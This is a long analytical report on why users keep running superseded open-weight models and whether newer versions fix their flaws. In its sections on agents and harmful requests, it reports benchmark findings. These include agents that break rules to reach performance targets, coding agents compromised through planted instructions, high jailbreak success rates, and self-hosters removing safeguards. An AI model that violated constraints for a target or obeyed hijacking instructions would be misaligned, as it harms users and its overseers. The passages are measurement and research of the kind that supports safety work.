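The developers of SpaceQwen, a model that estimates distances and sizes in images, had a similar experience. According to remyxai's *Making Your Weights Great*, they announced a better model, SpaceThinker, and pointed the old page to it, but SpaceQwen received more than 30,000 downloads over the weekend. They think people chose SpaceQwen because its existing rate of about 1,000 downloads a month made it look proven. This is one anecdote, and such a large jump could also be automated traffic.

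Interviews in earlier research suggested that engineers pay more attention to a model's popularity than to its maintenance or quality. Jones and colleagues found some support for the popularity explanation, as models with more downloads also had more derivatives. But the correlation was weak, so popularity is at most part of the explanation.

No one seems to have published a count of how many superseded versions have the link. Researchers could count them using public model cards, then compare downloads before and after developers added the link.

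### When software stops supporting an old model

A default can last only as long as the software around it still works. Many programs load models through Transformers, a code library that Hugging Face maintains. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* announcement, the library has added one to three new models a week over five years, and each one adds code to maintain. The *Transformers v5 release notes* describe version 5 as the first major release in five years and list changes that break compatibility, including the removal of many long-outdated features. InfoQ (2025) reported that the new version also supports fewer of the frameworks that run the models.

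LMMs Engine's *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide*, written for users of a model-training tool, shows how upgrading the Transformers library affects particular models. In that tool, Qwen3.5 needs version 5.3 or later of the library, while LLaVA-OneVision1.5, a model that interprets images, works only with versions below 5.0. Someone who wants to use both models has to maintain two installations. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-VL work with both older and newer versions of the library, so their users can upgrade it and keep the old model.

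Loss of support mainly puts pressure on users who keep their other software up to date. Banyongrakkul and colleagues attribute 13 changes to incompatible software, and in a related case a project dropped an older image model after the model ran poorly with a newer release of Transformers. But users can keep the same version of the library along with the model, and a model in an old file format remains usable if someone has converted its weights to a new one. On a hosted service, the host makes that decision and may retire the model. Users who host the model themselves can leave the whole installation unchanged, but will then miss later security fixes to the library as well as the corrected model.

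## How fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies keep old base models in use

When a developer publishes a successor, derivatives of the old model keep using the old weights until someone remakes them. Often the only person likely to do so is the volunteer who uploaded the derivative and never promised to maintain it. Researchers can now move an adapter to a new base model with little loss of accuracy, at least on narrow tasks, but the limited evidence on public derivatives suggests that their makers seldom move them to a new base.

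### What ties a derivative to its base model

A full fine-tune is a complete set of weights that someone made by training the base model further and saved in a separate file. A new release of the base model therefore has no effect on it. To fine-tune the new version in the same way, someone has to repeat the training, which takes computing time and usually the original training examples.

A quantized copy is much easier to remake. Making a four-bit copy means rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, which requires little or no training data. But each copy is made from one version of the model, so every new version needs its own copy, and people running the old copy have to find and download the new one.

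An adapter doesn't work without its base model. According to *Cross-LoRA* (2025), a paper on transferring adapters, owners must retrain or discard their adapters when the base model is replaced. If the old base model is open-weight, they can instead keep using it, which involves no extra work.

Some derivatives depend on more than one maker. Longpre and colleagues found that 7 per cent of downloads of popular models went to models with at least two rounds of derivation, such as a quantized copy of a fine-tune. That copy can't move to a new base until one person redoes the fine-tune and another quantizes it.

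### Why an adapter does not fit new weights

Most adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input x by tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W:

output = (W + BA)x

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain only 65,536. According to *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), an adapter of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B takes up 35 megabytes and has about 1 per cent as many weights as the model.

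Training fits the adapter's correction, BA, to one particular set of base weights, W. Suppose W is the single number 2 and the task needs 3, so training sets BA to 1. The developer then trains the base model further, and W becomes 2.6. Adding the old adapter now gives 3.6, but reaching 3 would take a correction of only 0.4. The task may also no longer need exactly 3, because the earlier layers have changed too, which changes this layer's input, x.

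If the old base model's weights are W and the new version changes them by D, applying the old adapter's update BA gives W + D + BA. The adapter was trained only with W. A small D may do little harm, but a large one can make the adapter's correction wrong for most inputs.

Often an old adapter's corrections can't be added to a newer model's weights, because the two models are built differently. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24, and 18 of those use a different attention mechanism with different matrices, so many of the old adapter's corrections have no matching matrix in the new model.

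### Moving an adapter to a new base model

Chen and colleagues measured how well personal adapters work after the base model changes. For each of 19 people, they trained an adapter to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film. They then replaced Qwen3-4B with a later version that has the same structure, so the old adapters still loaded. Average accuracy fell from 58.9 to 51.6 per cent, with declines for 18 of the 19 people. The old adapters still did better than a general film-tagging adapter made for the new version, which reached 44.5 per cent. An old adapter on updated weights can therefore lose accuracy without failing outright, and a user who doesn't test it may not notice.

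Distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce an old one's answers, is more reliable when the structure changes. Chen and colleagues used the old base model and adapter to estimate the probability of each tag for a set of films, then trained an adapter on the new base to match those probabilities. The table shows the change in accuracy from the old model and adapter, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
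|---|---|---|---|
| General adapter, no personal training | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| Distillation on public film descriptions | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Distillation on films from the person's history | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Retraining on the person's films and tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

Distillation on public descriptions is the most relevant result for abandoned adapters because, in principle, anyone with the old base and the published adapter files could do it without anything else from the original maker. However, the models were small and the task was narrow. When the task was writing headlines, retraining on the person's own headlines was clearly better than distillation. Even the best distilled film taggers made mistakes on 13 to 15 per cent of the items the old model had got right.

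Other methods convert the adapter's numbers directly. One of them, LoRASuite, then trains the converted adapter further on task data. Before the Phi upgrade, the old model with its adapter had an accuracy of 57.0 per cent. The new model scored 8.9 per cent with the converted adapter and 26.2 per cent after further training on up to 100 labelled examples, no better than the 26.3 per cent it scored without an adapter. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of LoRASuite because the published code didn't support these models, so the results may understate how well the method works.

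*Trans-LoRA* (Wang and Antognini, 2024) had earlier made a stronger claim for distillation, reporting lossless transfer using synthetic examples. When Chen and colleagues adapted its way of choosing examples to film tagging, the new adapters scored 1.3 to 2.1 points below the old ones. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) proposes training adapters so that they keep working after the base model is updated, but this does not help with adapters people already have.

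Full fine-tunes may be easier to move between closely related versions. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) subtracts the old base model's weights from the fine-tune's and adds the difference to the new base, with no further training. The result often performed about as well as the new version's own fine-tune. But Chen and colleagues' users lost seven points with essentially the same addition, so how hard it is to move a derivative to a new base probably depends on how much the weights changed and what the fine-tuning was for.

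Retraining also takes a lot of computing time for anyone with many adapters. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, estimate that a company with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 hours on a data-centre graphics card, at four hours per adapter. Their method starts from a weighted mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model. On one language task it reached the target accuracy in 8 hours instead of 71. But they simulated the base model updates with extra training instead of using real successors, and the method still needs training data for the task. Makers of public adapters may no longer have their training data, and *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this as one reason why retraining adapters for image generators is often impractical.

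### How often makers change the base model

There seems to be no published count of how often makers of popular derivatives release a new version on a newer base model. The closest evidence is in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, which compared successive versions of models on the hub. The base model changed in 13 per cent of major new versions and in none of the minor ones. Makers who were still updating their models therefore usually kept the old base, though a better one may not always have been available. The comparison does not cover makers who had stopped updating their models.

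DeepSeek's R1 distillations are popular derivatives of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. DeepSeek made these six smaller models by training the existing ones on R1's answers, and released them with R1 in January 2025. Alibaba replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 three months later. The table uses Lambert and Brand's download totals from 23 May 2026, with averages calculated from each model's age.

| Model | Released | Total downloads | Average per month |
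|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | September 2024 | 22.2 million | 1.1 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 24.7 million | 1.5 million |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 34.1 million | 2.7 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | December 2024 | 11.9 million | 0.7 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | January 2025 | 4.6 million | 0.3 million |

DeepSeek's derivative of Qwen2.5-32B has more downloads than Alibaba's own chat version, so counting only Alibaba's version would miss more than half of the two models' combined downloads.

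DeepSeek made one similar model on a newer base in May 2025, when it trained Qwen3-8B on answers from an updated R1. It did not release new 32-billion or 70-billion-parameter versions at the same time. Users of the 32-billion-parameter derivative who wanted a newer base could switch to Qwen3-32B, which can also reason step by step but was trained differently. Users of the 70-billion-parameter Llama derivative had no newer Llama of that size to move to.

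The totals don't show how many of the 24.7 million downloads came after Qwen3 appeared. The weekly download histories that Longpre and colleagues compiled could show this for the first four months. Measuring how long people keep downloading a derivative after its maker has abandoned it would require a longer series.

### What the share of new derivatives measures

Lambert and Brand's monthly figures show which base models people choose for new derivatives. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama each kept about 10 per cent from May 2025 despite few new releases.

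A model family can also lose nearly all its share of new derivatives. Mistral's share was 57 per cent in December 2023, but by February 2026 all European developers together, including Mistral, had 4 per cent. It is unclear why Llama kept more of its share, though the many existing tutorials and training scripts may be part of the reason.

These shares count each derivative once, in the month its maker uploads it, so they don't show whether anyone still uses it. An old model's share can also fall while just as many people are building on it. If makers uploaded 5,000 derivatives in one month and 20,000 in a later one (invented figures), 44 per cent of the first total and 11 per cent of the second would both be 2,200. Meta's share of all the derivatives made since 2023 is probably higher than its share of new ones, because the total includes the months when Llama led.

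The count also omits much of what people run at home. Lambert and Brand leave out re-uploads in the GGUF and MLX formats because these would inflate the number of fine-tunes. That is sensible for measuring which models developers build on, but it removes many of the quantized copies that keep an old version in use. They also count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and a tag naming a base model on their list. A fine-tune of DeepSeek's Llama derivative would presumably count towards DeepSeek if its maker tagged only that derivative. Adapters that nobody uploads don't appear in the count.

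### The part played by independent uploaders

Many derivatives come from people with no connection to the base model's developer. Longpre and colleagues examined the 200 most downloaded models in each week, counting at most one download of each model per user per day. Unaffiliated uploaders received 17 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Most of the rise came by 2023, when unaffiliated uploaders already had 34 per cent, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion had led many hobbyists to make their own versions. The unaffiliated share has barely changed since 2024.

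Organized groups of repackagers have grown more recently. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, convert other developers' models into formats that popular programs can run. Together they received over 22 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. This suggests that they often speed up migration, since many home users can't run a successor until someone has converted it.

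The same study is much less informative about old derivatives because its main analysis counts only downloads of models less than a year old at the time. Longpre and colleagues chose this limit because models from before 2023 receive a disproportionate number of downloads, many of them from outdated automated software. The limit excludes many of these automated downloads, but also any downloads that reflect continued use of old derivatives.

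Re-uploading can also make an old model look new. Runway, which hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the 2022 model from the hub in August 2024, and other users uploaded copies. In Longpre and colleagues' list of models created over the following year, one copy received 2.4 per cent of downloads, second to DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8 per cent. Another copy, labelled as an archive, received 1.1 per cent.

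## Whether the newer version removes the flaw

A user who moves to a newer version avoids only the flaws that its developer has fixed. When researchers ran the same tests on successive versions of open-weight models, the newer ones mostly made fewer errors and wrote more secure code. Results were mixed for refusing harmful requests and for behaving well as an agent, and some updates made a model worse.

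### Noticed errors, hidden flaws and wanted flaws

Users' choice of model encourages developers to correct flaws that users can see and want fixed. Users notice wrong answers to maths problems and programs that crash, and they compare models by these errors. Public rankings also measure them, so a developer that reduces them can expect to gain users.

Hidden flaws don't affect which version users choose, because the output looks fine to them. A model may write a program that works but is open to attack, give a slanted account of a political event to someone who doesn't know the subject, or obey instructions that a stranger has planted in an email. A newer version will lack such a flaw only if the developer looked for it or removed it by accident.

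Some people want the flaw. A newer version that refuses more firmly is worse for someone who wants help with a crime, so that person has a reason to keep using the older one. People with harmless purposes may also resist moving, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests tends to refuse some innocent ones too.

One user may not notice a flaw that another user wants. An insurer that upgrades its claims model for accuracy may also get a model that refuses more firmly to write malware, without noticing the change, but its old copy was unlikely to be used for that. Migration can therefore correct such a flaw in most copies while missing the copies most likely to be used for harm.

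### Fewer errors from one DeepSeek version to the next

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek versions in September 2025: R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the later V3.1. The table shows the share of tasks each version solved, based on figures CAISI published in December 2025.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
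| Cybersecurity challenges (Cybench) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 58.3% | 73.3% | 77.6% |
| Competition maths (SMT 2025) | 75.0% | 87.6% | 86.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Knowledge questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 82.7% | 81.9% | 82.2% |

R1-0528 did better than R1 on every test except the last, where the difference was under one point. V3.1 then improved clearly on software repair but did slightly worse in science and on one of the maths tests. On average, a user who moved from R1 to either newer version would have seen fewer errors, though the newer version could still fail on some cases that R1 handled.

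Even with this advantage, the update had fewer downloads than R1 in Lambert and Brand's counts. Users' preference for fewer errors encourages correction, but the effect can be weak.

### Programs that work but are not secure

Insecure code is a typical hidden flaw, because a program can pass every test its user runs and still be open to attack. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured this flaw in 32 models from seven developers, five of which publish their weights. Each model attempted each of 119 programming tasks 100 times. The researchers tested whether every program worked and whether it was secure, then calculated the gap between the share that worked and the share that passed both tests.

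The next table shows how the gap changed, in percentage points, from the first of three releases. For one attempt, the gap is the share of all programs that worked but were insecure. For 50 attempts, it is the share of tasks on which a model produced at least one working program but no secure one. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and a dash means the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

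| Releases compared | Middle release, one attempt | Newest release, one attempt | Middle release, 50 attempts | Newest release, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3.5-397B | – | −5.0 | +7.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | – | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| GLM-4.5, 4.7, 5.2 | – | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.7 Code | – | −3.7 | +3.6 | – |
| MiniMax M2.1, M2.5, M3 | – | −5.6 | – | −8.5 |

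In all five families, the newest release wrote secure, working programs more often than the first. But none of the middle releases clearly narrowed the gap on a single attempt, which is how most people use a model. Over 50 attempts, three of them widened it. A user who upgraded once and stopped might have got no security benefit. Across all seven families, including the closed ones, the newest flagships still produced working but insecure programs in 13 to 28 per cent of attempts.

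The averages also don't show how differently individual weaknesses changed. Cross-site scripting, a fault in web pages that lets an outsider's code run in a visitor's browser, became much rarer in programs by the DeepSeek and MiniMax flagships. It remained in practically all of Qwen's working programs for the relevant tasks, and Moonshot's results got worse. DeepSeek's newest models handled untrusted data insecurely in almost every working program that involved it, a higher rate than before. Failure to clean text before writing it to a log stayed near the maximum in every family. Some of these findings rest on only one or two tasks, so they are more useful as examples of variation between weaknesses than as estimates of how common each fault is.

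The improvement may be smaller in practice than in the table, for two reasons. The tasks are older than most of the models, so newer versions may have seen the answers in training. Some of the safer successors are also much larger. DeepSeek went from 671 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion, and GLM from 355 billion to 744 billion, so hardware that could barely run the old version can't run the new one. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 284 billion parameters, would fit on the old hardware, but its single-attempt gap is 5.9 points wider than V4 Pro's and only about 3.5 points narrower than V3's.

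Owners of smaller machines did better with Qwen. The study's estimates imply that the gap on one attempt narrowed by about 6 points from Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.5-27B, slightly more than between the corresponding flagships. A well-equipped home user could run either model, and the newer one is no bigger.

Moving to newer versions of Llama brought no measurable improvement. *Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout on the same 119 tasks, with ten attempts each. The gap rose and fell slightly between versions, but no change from Llama 3 was statistically significant. The gap for Llama 4 Scout was 25.2 per cent. All four versions left a cross-site scripting flaw in almost every working program where one was possible.

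Cannavale and colleagues interpreted this as stagnation among open-weight models, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved over the same period. The later study, which covered five open families, makes that explanation unlikely. The flaw seems to have persisted across Meta's releases while other developers reduced it.

### How newer versions behave as agents

Flaws of disposition are harder to notice when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task through software tools with nobody checking each step. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports the largest improvement between two open versions. It compared Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.8-27B on 812 combinations of a task and a harness (the program through which a model acts), running each combination four times.

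With the older model, 698 of the combinations (86 per cent) were compromised in at least one run, compared with 393 (48 per cent) with the newer one. Only five were compromised with the newer model alone. Among the combinations compromised at least once with both models, the average share of compromised runs fell from 96.1 to 76.2 per cent. The newer model is still far from safe, but it has the same number of parameters as the older one, so many users could switch to it on the machine they already own.

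A different kind of misconduct changed much less. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule would help them reach a performance target. Four AI judges scored the severity of any violation from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as misconduct. In four pairs of older and newer open models, from the Kimi, Qwen, GLM and MiniMax families, the rate of misconduct changed by no more than 7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

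Each model went through only about 80 runs, so the benchmark could easily have missed a modest improvement. GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 broke the rules about as often as their predecessors, but less seriously. The average severity score fell from 1.96 for GLM-4.6 to 0.92 for GLM-5.1, and from 1.68 for MiniMax M2 to 1.37 for M2.7.

CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek versions show some flaws lessening and others worsening between versions. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, ahead of the later and mostly more capable V3.1. Agents using R1-0528 were still, on average, 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

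R1-0528 was also the most censored of the Chinese models that CAISI had tested by December 2025, which included the original R1. The May 2025 update therefore reduced errors but increased the model's agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. DeepSeek may not consider that agreement a flaw, in which case users who object to it have little reason to expect a later version to remove it.

CAISI is a US agency, and the announcement of its DeepSeek results presented them as proof of American dominance. That is a reason to read its comparisons between American and Chinese models carefully, but it matters much less for its comparisons between DeepSeek versions.

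### Readiness to help with harmful requests

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models tested. If R1-0528 was also the most secure DeepSeek version on this test, the original R1 answered at least 94 per cent, so the update lowered the rate by at most six percentage points, and V3.1 did no better than R1-0528.

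Safety in Google's Gemma family got worse before it improved. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to find requests that would produce harmful answers, running it three times on one model from each of four generations. The table gives the average share of the resulting requests that succeeded, overall and for three types of harm.

| Model | Overall | Cybercrime | Misinformation | Chemical and biological |
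|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

Gemma 3 had the highest overall rate. Two of the three problems shown almost disappeared in Gemma 4, but misinformation remained far more common than in Gemma 2. Because each model had only three runs, Mitra treats the pattern as indicating a direction, not as statistically established. Gemma 2's rate ranged from 9.7 to 30.6 per cent across runs, but every run on Gemma 3 produced a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Gemma 3 also gave the most harmful answers to 400 requests that the search had not altered.

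The exact rates depend on the labels of an 8-billion-parameter model that judged which answers were harmful. A larger model gave the same label to 34 of the 46 answers labeled harmful that Mitra rechecked. The Gemma 4 model is more than twice the size of the Gemma 3 one, so some users would have needed better hardware to run the safer version.

More recent government tests do not settle the question for two important model families. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, so the results do not show whether DeepSeek had dealt with the weaknesses found in R1-0528. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did examine safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without openly malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than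 other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. These findings compare GLM-5.2 with its rivals and do not establish whether it was safer than GLM-5.1.

Even a newer version that firmly refuses harmful requests offers limited protection because, as CAISI points out, people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. Someone who wants harmful help can therefore switch to the newer version for its greater ability and remove the refusals. DeepSeek V3.1 solved more than twice as many cybersecurity challenges as R1, so such a user could do more harm after switching.

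### Users who kept Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-known case of users rejecting a stricter successor is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022. The company had filtered the training images more strictly than for version 1.5, mainly to remove sexual content, and the new model was much less able to produce such images. Many users objected and stayed with 1.5.

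People stayed with version 1.5 for different reasons. Version 2.0 also had a new component for interpreting prompts and was worse at imitating named artists, so even people with no interest in sexual images had reason to complain. Hobbyists then made adapters and fine-tunes for 1.5 that did not work with 2.0, which gave later users another reason to choose the older model. The outcome therefore doesn't show how many people stayed because 1.5 lacked the filter.

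In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that they had found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the public dataset that supplied the training images for 1.5. They urged that models based on 1.5 without added safety measures be withdrawn and, where possible, no longer distributed. Many users had valued 1.5 for its lack of restrictions, but hardly any of them had known about this flaw. The stricter filter in 2.0 probably removed some of the illegal images along with the legal ones. If so, people who rejected 2.0 also turned down a partial fix for a problem that nobody had yet reported.

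The Stanford recommendation did not end the use of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Almost three years after Stability AI published a successor, people were still downloading many of the copies that others had uploaded after Runway removed the original repository. These download figures come from Longpre and colleagues' data, which end in August 2025 and leave out people who already had the files. The number of people using 1.5 today is unknown.

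### Whether users get the correction without seeking it

An optimist could argue that most users don't need to care about safety to get safety fixes, because developers improve safety and performance in the same release, and users upgrade for better answers. This can be tested with r, the harm a flaw does in the newer version relative to the older one. The table estimates r by dividing the newer version's failure rate by the older one's.

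| Change of version | Flaw tested | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Harmful answers | 0.36 | Partly fixed |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B | Coding agent compromised | 0.56 | Partly fixed |
| GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1 | Agent misconduct | 0.82 | No clear change in rate |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | Agent misconduct | 0.84 | No clear change in rate |
| Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 | Harmful answers | 0.89 | No clear change |
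| Kimi K2-0905 to K2.6 | Agent misconduct | 1.04 | No clear change |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.6-27B | Agent misconduct | 1.12 | No clear change |
| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | Harmful answers | 1.77 | Worse |

A failure rate in a test is only a rough measure of real-world harm, and the individual values are uncertain, but none is close to zero and most are close to 1. By this measure, more than half of the flaw would remain if every user of Qwen3.5-27B moved to Qwen3.8-27B. The results for code are more encouraging, since the newest release was more secure in every open family except Llama.

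The reply is most convincing over several releases. Someone who went from Gemma 2 straight to Gemma 4, or from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2, probably ended up with a safer model without trying to. The reply is weak for single updates, because Gemma 3 and several of the middle releases in the coding study were worse in some respects than the versions they replaced. Users who upgrade rarely are the most likely to stay on one of these versions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test of agents in longer exchanges, also found lower risk in newer versions of some families, though the size of the reduction varied by family.

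The evidence of improvement is weaker for earlier generations of models. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) compared successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on questions designed to mislead them or get past their refusals, and did not find the newer versions more robust. Developers may have become better at combining safety with performance since then, though the studies used different tests.

Better performance can even replace a noticed error with a hidden flaw. A program that doesn't run is rarely deployed, while one that runs but is insecure may be. For example, in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the share of programs that worked rose from 69 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed Google models, but the share of all programs that worked and were insecure barely changed. Working programs were therefore more likely to be secure, but users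 still received a working, insecure program about as often per request, and saw fewer failures that might prompt a closer look.

Many widely used models seem to have no recent comparison of this kind, including Mistral's 7-billion-parameter versions, the small Llama models that make up so much of the download traffic, and fine-tunes. Further training can weaken a base model's refusals, so a fine-tune that its maker has moved to a safer base would need its own test.

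## How much use of a flawed version remains over time

Even when a newer version removes a flaw, the old version does harm for as long as people keep using it. If 5 per cent of users never leave the old version and half of the remaining others leave every six months, 6.5 per cent of the original use remains after three years. The old version's total use over those three years is about ten times what it would be on a closed service that replaces the model for everyone after 30 days. The departure figures are illustrative because nobody seems to have measured them for an open-weight model, but records of unpatched software give some idea of what is realistic.

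### A model of leavers and stayers

A simple formula divides the users of the old version into those who will eventually leave and those who never will:

A(t) = A₀[(1 − f) · 2^(−t/h) + f]

A₀ is the use of the old version when its successor comes out, and A(t) is its use t years later. A fraction f of A₀ never goes away, and the rest halves with every half-life h. The table uses h = 6 months and f = 5 per cent. Six months is close to the speed at which Llama lost its share of traffic on OpenRouter, though measured lifespans in research are longer. The 5 per cent is a guess.

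| Time since the successor | Leavers still on the old version | Permanent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| 6 months | 47.5% | 5% | 52.5% |
| 1 year | 23.8% | 5% | 28.8% |
| 2 years | 5.9% | 5% | 10.9% |
| 3 years | 1.5% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |

After a little more than two years, permanent users outnumber the users who will eventually leave but haven't yet. After three years, permanent users account for about three quarters of the remaining use.

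Harm builds up over the whole period, so the sum of all use matters as well as the level at the end. Over T years it comes to

total = A₀[(1 − f) · (h/ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−T/h)) + f·T]

Over three years, users who eventually leave account for the equivalent of 0.67 years of use at the old version's initial level, and permanent users account for 0.15, for a total of about 0.82 years. A closed service that runs the model at full use for 30 days and then replaces it allows 0.08 years, about a tenth as much.

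The next table shows how the result depends on the two guesses.

| Half-life | Never leave | Use left after 3 years | Total over 3 years | Multiple of the closed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 5.0% | 0.49 years | 6 |
| 6 months | 0% | 1.6% | 0.71 years | 9 |
| 6 months | 5% | 6.5% | 0.82 years | 10 |
| 12 months | 5% | 16.9% | 1.35 years | 16 |

Over three years, total use depends more on how quickly most users leave than on whether a few never do. Cutting the half-life from six months to three removes 0.33 years of use, while having the permanent 5 per cent leave at the same six-month half-life as everyone else removes only 0.11. With a six-month half-life, the permanent users would need almost 14 years to accumulate as much use as everyone else. If harm is spread evenly over use, a developer would therefore prevent more of it by getting ordinary users to move early than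 by trying to move the permanent ones.

The formula assumes that the successor doesn't have the flaw, but tests of real successors seldom confirm this. It also assumes that nobody new starts using the old version, which is unlikely in a market growing this fast.

### A falling share can hide growing use

A version's share of all use can shrink while more people use it than before. Suppose total use grows by a factor g each year and the version's share halves every H years. After one year, its absolute use has changed by a factor of g · 2^(−1/H). This is below 1 only if

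H < ln 2 / ln g

The use of a flawed version falls in absolute terms only if its share shrinks faster than total use grows. Lambert and Brand report that cumulative downloads of the open language models they track rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026, a factor of six. If total use grew at that rate, a version's share would have to halve in less than 4.6 months for its absolute use to fall.

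However, cumulative downloads are a poor measure of use, and especially of its growth. Even at a constant 10 million downloads a month, the total rises from 40 million after four months to 160 million after sixteen. The sixfold rise also comes from comparing filtered data with partly unfiltered data.

Even so, the rise implies about 142 million downloads a month in the year to March 2026, up from at most 21 million a month over the previous sixteen months, so accumulation alone does not explain it. If total use only doubles each year (g = 2), the flawed version's share has to halve in less than 12 months for its use to fall, which is much easier to achieve than under faster growth.

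The Stochastic Parrot's audit found growth between these two rates. Total downloads rose 2.8-fold in a year, so a share had to halve in less than 8.1 months for absolute downloads to fall. Meta's share halved every 6.7 months, which was just fast enough. If the market had grown sixfold, Meta's downloads would have risen by about 70 per cent despite the same fall in share.

If the 5 per cent who never leave are a fixed group of people, their use stays constant as total use grows. But if new projects keep copying old settings, the old version may keep 5 per cent of the growing total. In that case, with g = 2 and a six-month half-life for the rest of its share, absolute use would fall to 44 per cent of its initial level after about two years and then start rising. After three years it would be at 52 per cent, eight times the 6.5 per cent in the first table.

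### What happened after Log4Shell

Log4Shell is a well-documented case of a software flaw that outlasted its fix. Researchers disclosed it in late 2021 in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to log events. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server by getting the server to log a particular string of text. The maintainers published a fixed version within days, and governments and companies made a major effort to install it.

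In 2025, developers downloaded more than 42 million copies of Log4j that still contained the flaw, or 13 per cent of all Log4j downloads, according to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). Sonatype has first-hand data because it maintains Maven Central, the main public repository of Java libraries, but it also sells tools for managing the problem.

The decline seems to have stopped. Sonatype's research in 2022 put the vulnerable share of downloads at 40 per cent, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Sonatype's *State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024) put it at 13 per cent, and it was the same a year later. In the formula, f would be about 13 per cent. If nearly every download was vulnerable at first, the half-life for the rest was at most seven and a half months. Three measurements can hardly test a formula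 with two adjustable numbers, but they do fit its shape, a fast fall followed by a plateau. With f = 13 per cent and a half-life of six months, three-year use comes to 1.01 years, twelve times that of the closed service.

Even if flawed versions keep a constant share of downloads, the number of times they are downloaded may grow. Total downloads from Maven Central rose 19 per cent in 2025. If Log4j's downloads rose at the same rate and the vulnerable share stayed constant, downloads of its vulnerable versions also rose 19 per cent.

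The level at which use of a flawed version plateaus depends on local practice, so organizations can evidently change it. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) compares the ten countries with the most developers and finds that the vulnerable share ranges from 8 per cent in Brazil and France to 29 per cent in India.

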